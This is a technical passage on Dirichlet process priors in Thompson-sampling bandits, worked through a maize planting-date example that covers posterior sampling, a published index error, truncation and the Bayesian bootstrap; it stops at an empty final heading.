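No such $\mu$ exists for all distributions on $[0,1]$. The reward distribution of an arm that always returns 0.31 has a density with respect to $\mu$ only if $\mu$ gives positive weight to the point 0.31. The same holds for every other point of the interval, but a σ-finite measure can give positive weight to only countably many points. The problem remains if we consider only draws from the Dirichlet process, because each draw puts all its weight on its own random set of points, and no countable set contains them all.

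Bayes' rule fails in the farmer's first season, when the reward is exactly 0. Under the uniform base, almost every distribution drawn from the prior assigns that reward probability zero, so the likelihood is zero almost everywhere and Bayes' rule gives 0/0. After the observation, the probability of a zero reward follows Beta(1, 2), so it is positive with probability one. Multiplying a prior by a likelihood can only redistribute probability among distributions the prior already covers, but this update moves all of it to a set of distributions that had prior probability zero.

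Conditioning needs less than a density. In the definition that Rivoirard gives, a posterior is a rule that assigns to each reward $x$ a distribution $\Pi(\cdot\mid x)$ over models, such that for every set $A$ of rewards and every set $C$ of reward distributions

$$P(X\in A,\ F\in C)=\int_A \Pi(C\mid x)\,dF_0(x).$$

A posterior in this sense exists under mild technical conditions, which distributions on the real line meet. The last step of the proof above verifies this equation for the Dirichlet process.

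In the running example, the equation by itself does not determine the posterior after a first failed harvest. The base is uniform, so a reward of exactly 0 has probability zero under $F_0$, and changing $\Pi(\cdot\mid x)$ at that single point leaves the integral the same. The formula defines the posterior there in the only way that varies continuously with the reward, so a first harvest of exactly zero leads to nearly the same beliefs about the distribution as a first harvest of 1 kg/ha. The problem does not recur in the second season, because by then the agent expects another exact zero with probability 1/3.

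A conjugate prior can still be hard to use. Vashishtha and Maillard give the example of neutral-to-the-right processes, a family that includes the Dirichlet process. Updating a member of this family gives another member, but nobody knows an explicit formula for the new member's parameters outside special cases such as the Dirichlet process.

### The next reward

The predictive distribution is the distribution of the next reward, averaged over the current posterior. The first step of the proof showed that a single reward from a Dirichlet process has the base distribution. Applied to the posterior, this gives

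$$X_{n+1}\mid X_1,\dots,X_n \;\sim\; \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+n}\,F_0+\frac{1}{\alpha+n}\sum_{i=1}^n\delta_{X_i}.$$

After rewards of 0, 0 and 0.8, the next reward is a fresh uniform draw with probability 0.4, exactly 0 with probability 0.4 and exactly 0.8 with probability 0.2.

Its variance is 0.132, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.6 t/ha. Ferguson's decomposition splits this variance into 0.033 from the prior guess, 0.085 from the spread of the observed harvests, and 0.013 from the difference between the prior mean and the sample mean. Five sixths of the total is the expected variance of the reward distribution, and the other sixth is the agent's uncertainty about that distribution's mean.

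Blackwell and MacQueen (1973), in *Ferguson Distributions Via Polya Urn Schemes*, turned the predictive rule into a construction of the process. Suppose first that there are finitely many possible rewards, each represented by a colour. An urn starts with $\alpha F_0(x)$ balls of colour $x$, where fractions of a ball are allowed. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, notes its colour, and puts it back with another of the same colour. With a continuous base distribution, the urn has a continuum of colours, and the draws follow the predictive formula above.

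The urn rule does not involve $F$, but Blackwell and MacQueen proved that the proportions of the colours in the urn converge with probability one to a random discrete distribution $F$, which is a draw from DP$(\alpha,F_0)$. Given $F$, the colours drawn are independent draws from it. For finitely many colours, the proof shows that a sequence of colours has the same probability under the urn as under independent draws from a random Dirichlet vector. For a continuum, they grouped the colours into finitely many classes and used the fact that an urn with grouped colours is still an urn of the same kind.

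An agent can therefore simulate rewards from the prior without generating the infinitely many points of a draw. In the urn, observing a reward makes the same reward more likely next time. This is consistent with the assumption that rewards are independent given the reward distribution, because the observation changes only the agent's beliefs about that distribution. For example, a failed harvest makes a farmer expect this planting date to fail more often, but it doesn't affect next year's weather.

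### Order and repeated values

Multiplying the predictive probabilities gives the probability of the whole sequence. For the order 0, 0, 0.8, the factors are 1 for a new value, 1/3 for a repeat of the only value so far, and 2/4 for another new value, so the product is 1/6. Each new value also contributes the density of $F_0$ at that point, which is 1 for the uniform base. For the order 0, 0.8, 0, the factors are 1, 2/3 and 1/4, which also multiply to 1/6, and 0.8, 0, 0 gives the same three factors.

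This holds in general. If $n$ rewards contain $K$ distinct values that occur $n_1,\dots,n_K$ times, and $F_0$ is continuous, the product is

$$\frac{\alpha^K\,(n_1-1)!\cdots(n_K-1)!}{\alpha(\alpha+1)\cdots(\alpha+n-1)}$$

times the densities of the distinct values. Only the counts appear in it, so the order is irrelevant. The agent can store each arm as a list of values and counts. This list can grow with every reward, whereas a Bernoulli arm needs only two numbers. The agent also cannot notice a trend: ten good harvests followed by ten bad ones lead to the same posterior as an alternating sequence.

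The same formula shows how strongly the prior expects repeats. Reward number $i+1$ is a fresh draw from $F_0$ with probability $\alpha/(\alpha+i)$, so with a continuous base the expected number of distinct values among $n$ rewards is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+i}.$$

For $\alpha=2$, the expected number of distinct rewards is about 8.4 in 100 draws and about 13 in 1000. If rewards came from a continuous distribution, 100 draws would give 100 distinct values, which has probability $2^{100}/101!$, or about $10^{-130}$, under the prior. The prior is therefore a very poor description of precisely measured yields.

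Ferguson noted that the cumulative distribution function of the posterior's base distribution converges uniformly to the true one, whatever the true one is. This happens because the empirical distribution function converges to the true one, while the weight on the prior guess, $\alpha/(\alpha+n)$, goes to zero as the number of rewards $n$ grows. With $\alpha=2$, that weight is about 2% after 100 rewards.

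Some statisticians remove the prior guess by letting $\alpha$ go to zero, and call the result noninformative. In the example, the expected reward then becomes the plain average, 0.267. *Topics in Nonparametric Bayesian Statistics* (2026) calls the label "noninformative" debatable, because the prior behaves peculiarly when the concentration is small. In the extreme case that Clayton and Berry describe, the concentration is zero and every reward from an arm equals the first one. Under that prior the farmer's third harvest could not have happened, since the chance of a new value after two rewards is $\alpha/(\alpha+2)$, which is zero when $\alpha = 0$. The limit of the posteriors is still a sensible summary of the data, but it does not come from updating a prior under which the data were possible.

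### What the update ignores

A reward of 0.80 in the farmer's third season raises the probability of exactly 0.80 and lowers the probability of every interval that doesn't contain it by a fifth. For example, the chance that the next reward lies between 0.785 and 0.795 falls from 0.5% to 0.4%. An interval of the same width around 0.10 also falls from 0.5% to 0.4%, while the interval from 0.795 to 0.805 rises from 0.5% to 20.4%. As in the prior, the distance between two yields makes no difference, whereas under a Gaussian model a reward of 0.80 would be evidence for 0.79 too.

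The same behaviour is an advantage for failed harvests, because a reward of exactly 0 does recur, and the agent learns its frequency without being told in advance that 0 is a special value.

Vashishtha and Maillard's algorithm also keeps a separate Dirichlet process for each arm and updates only the one for the arm just played. A failed harvest from one planting date therefore doesn't change the estimated rewards for planting two weeks later, although the same drought could ruin both crops.

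The failure to generalise to nearby values matters little when the agent cares only about the mean. If the third harvest had been 0.79 instead of 0.80, the expected reward would have been 0.358 instead of 0.36.

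## Sampling a reward distribution and its mean from the posterior

After rewards of 0, 0 and 0.8, the farmer's posterior is a Dirichlet process with concentration 5 and expected reward 0.36. For Thompson sampling, the agent needs a random draw from this posterior and the mean of that draw. Stick-breaking works because the posterior is a Dirichlet process, but it becomes slow as data accumulate. The fractions come from Beta$(1,\alpha+n)$, so each break removes on average only $1/(\alpha+n+1)$ of the remaining stick. After 1,000 rewards with $\alpha=2$, the expected remainder falls below 0.1% only after about 6,900 breaks, and nearly all of them assign weight to rewards that the agent has already stored. The agent can sample faster by drawing one weight for each stored reward and using stick-breaking only for the prior's share of the weight.

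### Splitting a draw into prior and data

A draw $F$ from the posterior after $n$ rewards has the same distribution as

$$F = W_0\,Q_0+\sum_{i=1}^n W_i\,\delta_{X_i},\qquad (W_0,W_1,\dots,W_n)\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha,1,\dots,1),$$

where $Q_0$ is a draw from the prior DP$(\alpha,F_0)$, independent of the weights.

The formula follows from the gamma recipe for Dirichlet vectors. Take any partition of the reward range. Under the posterior, the parameter of a cell $B$ is $\alpha F_0(B)$ plus the number of rewards in $B$, and the recipe uses one gamma variable with that shape. Shapes add when independent gamma variables are summed, so we can split this variable into a prior piece with shape $\alpha F_0(B)$ and a piece with shape 1 for each reward in the cell. The prior pieces from all the cells sum to a gamma variable with shape $\alpha$. Divided by that sum, they have the distribution of the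 cell probabilities of $Q_0$ and are independent of the sum. Dividing all the pieces by their total then gives the formula. Vashishtha's thesis proves a more general version, in which a Beta variable mixes two independent Dirichlet vectors.

The agent can therefore sample a mean in four steps:

1. Draw $G_0$ from the gamma distribution with shape $\alpha$, and $G_1,\dots,G_n$ from the gamma distribution with shape 1, all with scale 1.
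2. Divide each by the sum of all of them to get $W_0,\dots,W_n$.
3. Draw $Q_0$ from the prior by stick-breaking, stopping after $N$ points, and compute its mean $m_0$.
4. Return $m = W_0m_0+\sum_i W_iX_i$.

Chen, Dellaporta and colleagues (2025), in *Total robustness in Bayesian Nonlinear Regression*, also describe a posterior draw as a reweighting of the observed points and the prior. They fit a regression model to each draw, whereas a bandit agent needs only each draw's mean.

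### One draw after three seasons

Suppose the sampled gamma variables are $G_0=1.8$ for the prior and 0.3, 0.9 and 1.0 for the three harvests. Their sum is 4.0, so the weights are 0.45 for the prior and 0.075, 0.225 and 0.25 for the harvests.

For $Q_0$, use the earlier stick-breaking example, with weights 0.4, 0.15 and 0.225 at the points 0.61, 0.23 and 0.88. To keep the arithmetic short, put the remaining 0.225 on a fourth point, 0.46. The mean of $Q_0$ is then 0.58. Multiplying its weights by 0.45 and adding the harvests gives the sampled reward distribution:

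| Reward | Where it comes from | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Two failed harvests | 0.300 |
| 0.80 | Third harvest | 0.250 |
| 0.61 | Prior | 0.180 |
| 0.23 | Prior | 0.068 |
| 0.88 | Prior | 0.101 |
| 0.46 | Prior | 0.101 |

Its mean is $0.45\times0.58+0.25\times0.8=0.461$, or 4.6 t/ha. Another draw would give a different mean, and the average of these means over many draws approaches the posterior mean of 0.36.

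The two failed harvests received separate weights, but only the sum of those weights matters, so the agent could have drawn a single gamma variable with shape 2 for both. In general, it needs one gamma variable for each distinct reward, whose shape is the number of times that reward occurred.

### Adding one reward at a time

The same draw can be built up reward by reward. Let $Q_i$ be a draw from the posterior after $i$ rewards. Then, in distribution,

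$$Q_i = V_i\,\delta_{X_i}+(1-V_i)\,Q_{i-1},\qquad V_i\sim\mathrm{Beta}(1,\ \alpha+i-1).$$

The newest reward's weight is its share of a total of gamma variables. The newest reward contributes a variable of shape 1, and the prior and the first $i-1$ rewards together contribute one of shape $\alpha+i-1$, so the weight follows Beta$(1,\alpha+i-1)$. For the first reward this is Beta$(1,\alpha)$, the same distribution as the first fraction in stick-breaking for the prior. Drawing the location in that first break from $F_0$ gives a draw from the prior, and fixing it at an observed reward gives a draw from the posterior given that reward.

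In the example, the three fractions follow Beta(1, 2), Beta(1, 3) and Beta(1, 4), with means 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. The prior keeps on average

$$\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac45=\tfrac25$$

of the weight, and each harvest gets 1/5. These are the shares in the posterior base distribution. For any $n$, the same product telescopes to $\alpha/(\alpha+n)$.

For Thompson sampling to work, the agent has to draw fresh weights for every arm in every round, including the arms it did not play. Using the recursion to keep the last draw for each arm and mix in each new reward would take one random number per round, but an arm's draw would then change only when the agent plays that arm. If the stored draw for a good date happened to have a mean of 0.2 and the draws for another date settled near 0.3, the agent would never plant on the good date again.

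### An index error in the published formula

Vashishtha and Maillard and Vashishtha's thesis both give this recursion with $V_i$ drawn from Beta$(1,\alpha+i)$, whose second parameter is too large by one. Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, repeats the error and concludes that the prior's total weight follows Beta$(\alpha+1,n)$.

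With the printed formula, the fractions in the example follow Beta(1, 3), Beta(1, 4) and Beta(1, 5), so the prior keeps on average

$$\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac45\cdot\tfrac56=\tfrac12$$

of the weight. Ferguson's posterior formula requires $2/(2+3)=0.4$. The expected reward comes out as 0.383 instead of 0.36.

The slip can be traced in the thesis, which uses the concentration after the update, $\alpha_{i-1}+1$, as the second parameter, although its own lemma on mixing a point into a Dirichlet vector requires the concentration before the update. The neural-network paper is also inconsistent, because its posterior formula gives the prior an expected share of $\alpha/(\alpha+n)$, while its formula for the sampled weight gives $(\alpha+1)/(\alpha+1+n)$.

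The discrepancy matters most when there are few rewards or $\alpha$ is small. With $\alpha=2$ and 100 rewards, the prior gets 2.9% of the weight instead of 2.0%. With $\alpha$ close to zero and a single reward, it gets half the weight, although it should get almost none. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, the printed recursion therefore does not reduce to the Bayesian bootstrap, which spreads all the weight over the observed rewards. Vashishtha's paper says it does, and sets the prior weight to zero outright for its experiment in that limit.

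The experiments may well have used the correct weights despite the printed formula, because the algorithm listing in Vashishtha and Maillard's paper specifies the correct posterior. If they did not, the effect was roughly that of one extra observation's worth of prior weight per arm, which is small over 10,000 rounds. Anyone who implements the sampler from the papers should use $\alpha+i-1$, or draw the weights directly from Dir$(\alpha,1,\dots,1)$, which avoids the indexing error.

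### How much the sampled mean varies

The spread of the sampled means determines how much the agent explores, and it has a simple formula. Take a Dirichlet process with concentration $a$ whose base distribution has mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, and let $v$ be the variance of the random mean $m$. Start from the stick-breaking equation for the mean, $m=VY+(1-V)m'$, where $V$ now follows Beta$(1,a)$. Subtract $\mu$ from both sides, square and average. The cross term vanishes because $Y$ and $m'$ both have mean $\mu$, which leaves

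$$v=\mathbb{E}[V^2]\,s^2+\mathbb{E}[(1-V)^2]\,v=\frac{2}{(a+1)(a+2)}\,s^2+\frac{a}{a+2}\,v.$$

Solving for $v$ gives $v=s^2/(a+1)$. For the posterior, $a=\alpha+n$ and $s^2$ is the variance of the predictive distribution, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(m\mid X_1,\dots,X_n)=\frac{\text{predictive variance}}{\alpha+n+1}.$$

After the three harvests the predictive variance is 0.132, and dividing it by 6 gives the variance of the sampled mean, 0.022. The sampled mean therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.148, or 1.5 t/ha, compared with 3.6 t/ha for the next harvest. The earlier draw of 0.461 was ordinary, about 0.7 standard deviations above the average.

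The standard deviation shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt n$. If the predictive variance stayed at 0.132, the standard deviation would be 0.036 after 100 harvests. It would take about 7,000 harvests to fall to 0.0043, the gap (43 kg/ha) between the two best planting dates in the four-date table.

An agent that saves time by replacing the random mean $m_0$ of the prior draw with its average, 0.5, will explore too little. The sampled means still average 0.36, but their standard deviation falls from 0.148 to 0.128, because a quarter of the variance comes from uncertainty about $Q_0$. Putting the whole prior weight on a single random point from $F_0$ makes the standard deviation too large, at 0.182. Both errors shrink as the rewards outweigh the prior, but they are largest in the first few rounds, when exploration matters most.

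### Where to stop the prior draw

The representation is exact, but the computer has to truncate $Q_0$ after $N$ points, like any draw from the prior. The expected remainder, which goes to the last point, is

$$\left(\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+1}\right)^{N-1}.$$

The truncated draw has the right expected mean, since every location still comes from $F_0$. Its mean varies slightly too much, because the last point carries weight that should be spread over many points. Summing the squared weights shows that truncation raises the variance of $m_0$ by a fraction of $\alpha\,(\alpha/(\alpha+2))^{N-1}$. The table gives both errors for the truncation levels in the published experiments.

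| Experiment | $\alpha$ | $N$ | Expected remainder | Excess variance of $m_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits, main setting | 2 | 100 | $4\times10^{-18}$ | $3\times10^{-30}$ |
| Bandits, larger concentration | 20 | 300 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $8\times10^{-12}$ |
| Neural networks, reinforcement learning | 3 | 50 | $8\times10^{-7}$ | $4\times10^{-11}$ |
| Neural networks, regression | 10 | 50 | 0.009 | 0.001 |

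Vashishtha and Maillard chose $N$ by plotting the weights and dropping those below $10^{-10}$, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. They report similar results with $\alpha=20$ and 300 points, which took slightly more computation.

Vashishtha's neural-network paper proposes using only enough points to capture 99.9% of the weight on average. This takes about 10 points for $\alpha=1$, 25 for $\alpha=3$ and 73 for $\alpha=10$, so the 50 points in the paper's regression experiment are slightly too few. Under this rule, the main bandit setting would need fewer than 20 points instead of 100. The posterior draw also multiplies the remainder by $W_0$, which averages $\alpha/(\alpha+n)$, so truncation matters less with each observed reward.

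Instead of fixing $N$, the agent can keep breaking the stick until the remainder is below a tolerance $\varepsilon$. For rewards between 0 and 1, this puts the computed $m_0$ within $\varepsilon$ of the exact value in every draw, not only on average. Since $-\ln(1-V)$ has an exponential distribution with rate $\alpha$, the number of breaks is 1 plus a Poisson variable with mean $\alpha\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. A tolerance of one in a million takes about 29 breaks on average for $\alpha=2$ and about 277 for $\alpha=20$.

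### Running time

A Beta–Bernoulli agent draws one random number per arm in each round, while an agent with Dirichlet process posteriors draws a weight for every stored reward. The arms together hold $t$ rewards after $t$ rounds, so the work per round grows in proportion to $t$ and the total work grows with $t^2$. Over 10,000 rounds, the agent draws about 50 million reward weights. With six arms and 100 prior points per arm in each round, it also needs 6 million prior points, each with a fraction and a location. Beta–Bernoulli Thompson sampling needs 60,000 random numbers for the same problem.

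The measured difference is much smaller. Vashishtha and Maillard report about 18 seconds per run for a six-arm Bernoulli problem over 10,000 rounds, compared with 2 to 3 seconds for Beta–Bernoulli Thompson sampling. The difference is probably this small because numerical libraries draw thousands of weights in one fast call, while both programs have a similar overhead in each round. The gap would widen over longer runs, since ten times as many rounds need a hundred times as many reward weights.

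On the seven planting dates, their method took about 20 seconds, and non-parametric Thompson sampling (NPTS), a related algorithm that weights past rewards but has no prior draw, took about 16. The authors attribute the extra time to the prior draw, which stays the same size however many rewards the agent has stored. These running times wouldn't matter to a farmer who plants once a year, but they matter more for research. The authors averaged over 200 independent runs, which at 18 seconds each take an hour to compute for one curve.

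Several changes would reduce the computation without changing the distribution of the draws. When values repeat, the most effective is to group equal rewards. In the Bernoulli experiment every reward is 0 or 1, so three gamma variables per arm, including one for the prior, could replace thousands. The agent can also sample the prior means $m_0$ in advance, because their distribution does not depend on the data, as long as it uses each one only once. Vashishtha and Maillard plan to use another property, called self-similarity. If a draw from the posterior is restricted to one part of the reward range and rescaled, the result is also a draw from a Dirichlet process, independent of the rescaled draws on the other parts. A computer could therefore sample the parts in parallel.

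Precisely measured yields rarely repeat, so grouping helps only if the agent rounds them first. Rounding yields between 0 and 10 t/ha to the nearest 10 kg/ha leaves at most 1,001 distinct values, which limits the computation per arm no matter how many seasons the simulation runs. It shifts any sampled mean by at most 5 kg/ha. Unlike using a flat prior on rounded yields, rounding the data does not make the prior heavier, because its weight $W_0$ still comes from a gamma variable with shape $\alpha$.

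## Setting the base distribution and the concentration

An agent needs a base distribution and a concentration for each arm before it sees any rewards. The running example uses a uniform base on $[0,1]$ and $\alpha=2$, as Vashishtha and Maillard did for the maize problem. A farmer who knows something about maize can choose better settings. The support of $F_0$ sets which yields are possible, its mean sets the expected yield, and $\alpha$ sets how many observed harvests $F_0$ counts as.

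### The reward range

The support of $F_0$ should contain every reward that could occur. Suppose it stops at 10 t/ha, a reward of 1, and one season brings 12 t/ha, a reward of 1.2. The prior gave probability zero to everything above 1, so conditioning does not determine what the agent should believe after that season. The continuity argument used for a harvest of exactly zero doesn't help, because the prior also gave probability zero to all the rewards near 1.2.

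The agent can still apply the posterior formula, which adds a unit of weight at 1.2. Every later draw then gives some probability to exactly 1.2 and none to 1.1 or 1.3. The estimated mean eventually recovers as the data outweigh the prior. Before then, the prior can do harm, because no sampled mean can exceed 1 until a reward above 1 appears. If a date usually fails but occasionally gives a very large reward, the agent may drop it before observing one. For the same reason, Vashishtha and Maillard advise against a uniform base on $[0,1]$ when the reward noise has a sub-Gaussian parameter of 10.

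A range that is too wide can also distort the expected yield. With a uniform base from 0 to 100 t/ha and $\alpha=2$, the prior adds $100/(n+2)$ t/ha to the expected yield after $n$ harvests, which falls below 0.1 t/ha only after about 1,000 harvests. A farmer who wants to allow for rare large yields should put most of the base's weight on ordinary yields and only a thin tail above them.

### The expected reward and the confidence in it

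A Beta(1, 2) base has density $2(1-x)$, which falls steadily from 0 to 1. Its mean is 1/3, or 3.3 t/ha, its standard deviation is 0.236, and it gives a harvest below 1 t/ha a probability of 19%. To choose $\alpha$, the farmer can ask how far the true mean yield might be from 3.3 t/ha. Under the prior, the random mean has standard deviation $s_0/\sqrt{\alpha+1}$, where $s_0$ is the standard deviation of the base. If the farmer's answer is $d$, then

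$$\alpha=\left(\frac{s_0}{d}\right)^2-1.$$

For $d=0.1$, or 1 t/ha, this gives $\alpha\approx4.6$, so the guess counts for four or five seasons.

The table shows how much the choice matters after only three harvests, for the uniform base and rewards of 0, 0 and 0.8.

| Concentration $\alpha$ | Prior's share of the weight | Expected reward | Standard deviation of the sampled mean | Chance that the next harvest is exactly 0 |
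|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.300 | 0.177 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.360 | 0.148 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.470 | 0.064 | 0.09 |

With $\alpha=20$ the agent still expects 4.7 t/ha from a date that failed in two seasons out of three. The standard deviation of the sampled mean was already 0.063 before the three harvests, so they did not make the agent more certain. Their yields were near the ends of the range, which raised the predictive variance enough to offset the increase in concentration from 20 to 23.

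In a bandit problem, setting the base mean too low does more harm than setting it too high. Suppose every planting date has a Beta(1, 9) base, with mean 1 t/ha, and $\alpha=20$. The agent tries one date and learns that it yields about 3 t/ha. The sampled means of the other dates average 1 t/ha with a standard deviation of 0.2 t/ha, so the agent will hardly ever plant on those dates and the error will persist. If the base mean is too high, the agent plants on the date and corrects its estimate from the harvests.

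Vashishtha and Maillard tested an informative prior on the seven planting dates by giving the third date, which is the best, a Beta(1, 0.1) base. They found lower regret than with NPTS, even though they started NPTS with an artificial reward of 1 for that date and 0.01 for the others. The base has a mean of 0.91, or 9.1 t/ha if a reward of 1 stands for 10 t/ha. This is far above the true 3.6 t/ha, so the prior mostly makes the agent try the third date first. That date's expected reward drops below the 0.5 of an untried date with a uniform base after about six average harvests. The experiment shows the gain from a prior that favors the right arm, but they did not report what happens when the prior favors a wrong one.

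### One concentration for the mean and the shape

A farmer may know the average yield well but not how good and bad years are distributed around it. A Dirichlet process prior cannot express this. For a given base distribution, the prior standard deviations of the random mean $m$ and of the probability $F(A)$ of any set $A$ of yields are both proportional to $1/\sqrt{\alpha+1}$. Raising $\alpha$ to express more certainty about the mean therefore reduces the uncertainty about every probability by the same factor.

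In the maize data, the mean yields of the four simulated dates have a standard deviation of only 288 kg/ha. With the Beta(1, 2) base, matching that spread requires $\alpha\approx66$. The probability of a harvest below 1 t/ha is then 19%, give or take 5 points, and observing ten harvests with five below 1 t/ha would raise its expected value only to 23%. Under the same prior, the mean over the worst fifth of seasons varies between dates with a standard deviation of about 160 kg/ha, compared with 477 kg/ha in the simulations. The prior therefore describes the means well but greatly understates how much the bad years vary between dates.

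*Topics in Nonparametric Bayesian Statistics* describes a generalisation of the prior that draws the stick-breaking fractions from Beta$(a,b)$ instead of Beta$(1,\alpha)$. This gives more control over the skewness and kurtosis of random means, and the prior's influence shrinks at order $1/n^a$ instead of $1/n$ as data accumulate. The generalisation does not solve the farmer's problem, because the ratio of the two standard deviations stays the same. The equation $m=VY+(1-V)m'$ holds for any distribution of $V$, and under it the variance of $m$ is the variance of the base times a factor that is the same whether $m$ is a mean or the probability of a set.

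### The Bayesian bootstrap

A farmer with no prior guess might want to remove $F_0$ altogether. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, the prior's weight $W_0$ in a posterior draw vanishes, which leaves

$$F=\sum_{i=1}^n W_i\,\delta_{X_i},\qquad (W_1,\dots,W_n)\sim\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1).$$

DP$(n,F_n)$ is the Bayesian bootstrap, which Rubin introduced in *The Bayesian Bootstrap* (1981) as a Bayesian counterpart of the ordinary bootstrap. The ordinary bootstrap draws $n$ rewards with replacement from the observed ones, so each reward's weight is a multiple of $1/n$, whereas the Bayesian bootstrap uses continuous weights.

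After rewards of 0, 0 and 0.8, the weight on 0.8 follows Beta(1, 2), and the random mean is 0.8 times that weight. The random mean has an average of 0.267, which equals the mean of the three rewards, and a standard deviation of 0.189. The ordinary bootstrap gives the same average and a standard deviation of 0.218.

A single reward gets a weight of 1, so after one failed harvest every draw is a distribution in which the date always fails. The same happens after any number of identical rewards. A date that fails in 30% of seasons has a 9% chance of failing in both of its first two, and every draw would then give it no chance of success. Even when the rewards differ, every draw gives zero probability to values that have not occurred, so after rewards of 0, 0 and 0.8 the sampled mean cannot exceed 0.8.

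*Bootstrapped Thompson Sampling and Deep Exploration* (Osband and Van Roy, 2015) gives a two-arm problem in which bootstrapping with zero concentration usually fails. Arm 1 always gives a small reward $\varepsilon$. Arm 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability $2\varepsilon$ and 0 otherwise, so its mean is twice as high. The agent plays each arm once, and with probability $1-2\varepsilon$ it gets 0 from arm 2. Every bootstrap draw then gives arm 1 a mean of $\varepsilon$ and arm 2 a mean of 0, so the agent plays arm 1 forever. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, this happens in 98% of runs.

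### Artificial past rewards

To keep the agent exploring, Osband and Van Roy add artificial rewards to the data before each bootstrap draw. In their simulations, the agent generated one artificial reward per arm in every round, uniform on $[0,1]$. If arm 2's first reward is 0, the bootstrap splits the weight at random between that 0 and the artificial reward. The sampled mean then exceeds 0.01 with probability 94%, so the agent keeps trying arm 2. Over 20 simulations, the agent learned with artificial rewards and generally failed to learn without them, while the choice of bootstrap method mattered little.

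For Bernoulli rewards, a Beta$(a,b)$ prior with whole-number parameters is equivalent to adding $a$ artificial successes and $b$ artificial failures to each arm and applying the Bayesian bootstrap. For rewards with any finite set of values, adding one artificial reward of each value gives the flat Dirichlet prior, but this gives the prior too much weight when yields are measured finely. Osband and Van Roy therefore draw a fixed number $M$ of artificial rewards from a prior distribution, which they note largely corresponds to a Dirichlet process prior.

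The correspondence is close but not exact. The $M$ artificial rewards together receive a weight that follows Beta$(M,n)$, just as the prior does in a Dirichlet process with $\alpha=M$. But within that share, the mean of $M$ points with Dir$(1,\dots,1)$ weights has variance $2s_0^2/(M+1)$, twice the variance of the mean of a Dirichlet process draw. An agent that uses artificial rewards therefore explores somewhat more than one that uses the matching Dirichlet process, especially in the first rounds.

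Hjort (1991), in *Bayesian and Empirical Bayesian Bootstrapping*, proposed another way to include a prior. To approximate a posterior draw, the agent samples $n+\alpha$ rewards from the predictive distribution and averages them. In the running example with $\alpha=2$, the agent averages five rewards, each drawn from the uniform distribution with probability 0.4, equal to 0 with probability 0.4, and equal to 0.8 with probability 0.2. The averages have a standard deviation of 0.162, compared with 0.148 for the exact posterior.

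### Whether the limit is uninformative

*A New Bayesian Bootstrap for Quantitative Trade and Spatial Models* (2025) still calls the limit $\alpha\to0$ "uninformative", a debatable label. Sohn and Ročková (2026) describe the limit more carefully as "fully data-driven" in *Private Generative Bootstrap via Blocking*.

The best argument for the label comes from Terenin and Draper (2017), in *A Noninformative Prior on a Space of Distribution Functions*. The physicist E. T. Jaynes held that someone who knows nothing about a success probability $\theta$ should have the same beliefs after multiplying the probabilities of success and failure by any two positive constants and rescaling them to sum to one. This adds a constant to the log-odds, $\log(\theta/(1-\theta))$, so the prior must be flat in the log-odds. Its density in $\theta$ is proportional to $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$, the limit of Beta$(a,b)$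 as both parameters go to zero. Terenin and Draper extend his argument to any finite number of outcomes and then to whole distributions, and show that DP$(\varepsilon,F_0)$ approximately satisfies the requirement when $\varepsilon$ is small, whatever the base.

Terenin and Draper's argument deliberately leaves out the prior's effect on the posterior, which is what the critics object to. A prior that is flat in the log-odds has infinite total weight, but only a finite part of it lies between success probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99. Almost all of the weight is therefore on arms that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail. The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about what ignorance means. Terenin and Draper take it to mean that relabelling the problem changes nothing, while the critics take it to mean not ruling out outcomes in advance.

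Rubin warned that the Bayesian bootstrap rests on "somewhat peculiar model assumptions" and that its conclusions are sensitive to them. A passage quoted in *Beyond Objective Priors for the Bayesian Bootstrap Analysis of Survey Data* gives one of these assumptions, that every possible value has already appeared in the sample.

Benavoli, Mangili and colleagues (2014), in *Imprecise Dirichlet process with application to the hypothesis test on the probability*, offer an alternative. Ruggeri (2010), in *Nonparametric Bayesian robustness*, had already studied Dirichlet processes whose parameters are specified with uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues fix the concentration at a number $s$ and use every possible base distribution at once. This is the imprecise Dirichlet process. Instead of one expected reward it gives an interval, which for rewards between 0 and 1 is

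$$\frac{\sum_i X_i}{s+n}\ \le\ \mathbb{E}[m\mid X_1,\dots,X_n]\ \le\ \frac{s+\sum_i X_i}{s+n}.$$

Before any data, the interval for the mean is the whole range from 0 to 1. After the three harvests with $s=1$, it runs from 0.20 to 0.45. Its width is $s/(s+n)$, so with $s=1$ it halves after one reward. The probability of a yield above 8 t/ha, the best seen so far, lies between 0 and 0.25, whereas the Bayesian bootstrap gives exactly 0.

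Benavoli and colleagues used Dirichlet process priors to test whether one treatment tends to give better outcomes than another. Their test reports no decision when the answer depends on the base distribution. With 20 observations, this happened in at most almost 20% of cases, and in those cases a test based on the Bayesian bootstrap did little better than random guessing.

An agent that must act, such as a farmer who has to plant somewhere each season, cannot suspend judgement as the test does, but it could act on the upper end of the interval. With $s=1$, this puts all the prior weight on the largest possible reward, which is the same as adding one artificial reward of that size, as NPTS does.

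Hjort gave two arguments for Rubin's method in 1991. The first is that five approaches give the same confidence intervals to first order in large samples: the exact Dirichlet process posterior, Hjort's resampling scheme, Rubin's bootstrap, the ordinary bootstrap and classical large-sample theory. This helps little in a bandit problem, because the agent stops playing arms that look bad and so has only small samples from them.

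His second argument, which does not depend on ignorance, is that the Bayesian bootstrap is a Bayesian analysis whose prior comes from the data. The prior's base is the empirical distribution of $a$ of the $n$ rewards, and its concentration is $a$. Updating on the other $n-a$ rewards gives a total weight of 1 at each of the $n$ observations, which is the Bayesian bootstrap. If the farmer builds the prior from the two failed harvests, it has a weight of 2 at zero, and the third harvest adds a weight of 1 at 0.8. The argument justifies the method for a moderate sample, but not after a single reward, which cannot be split between the prior and the update.

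### Estimating the prior from data

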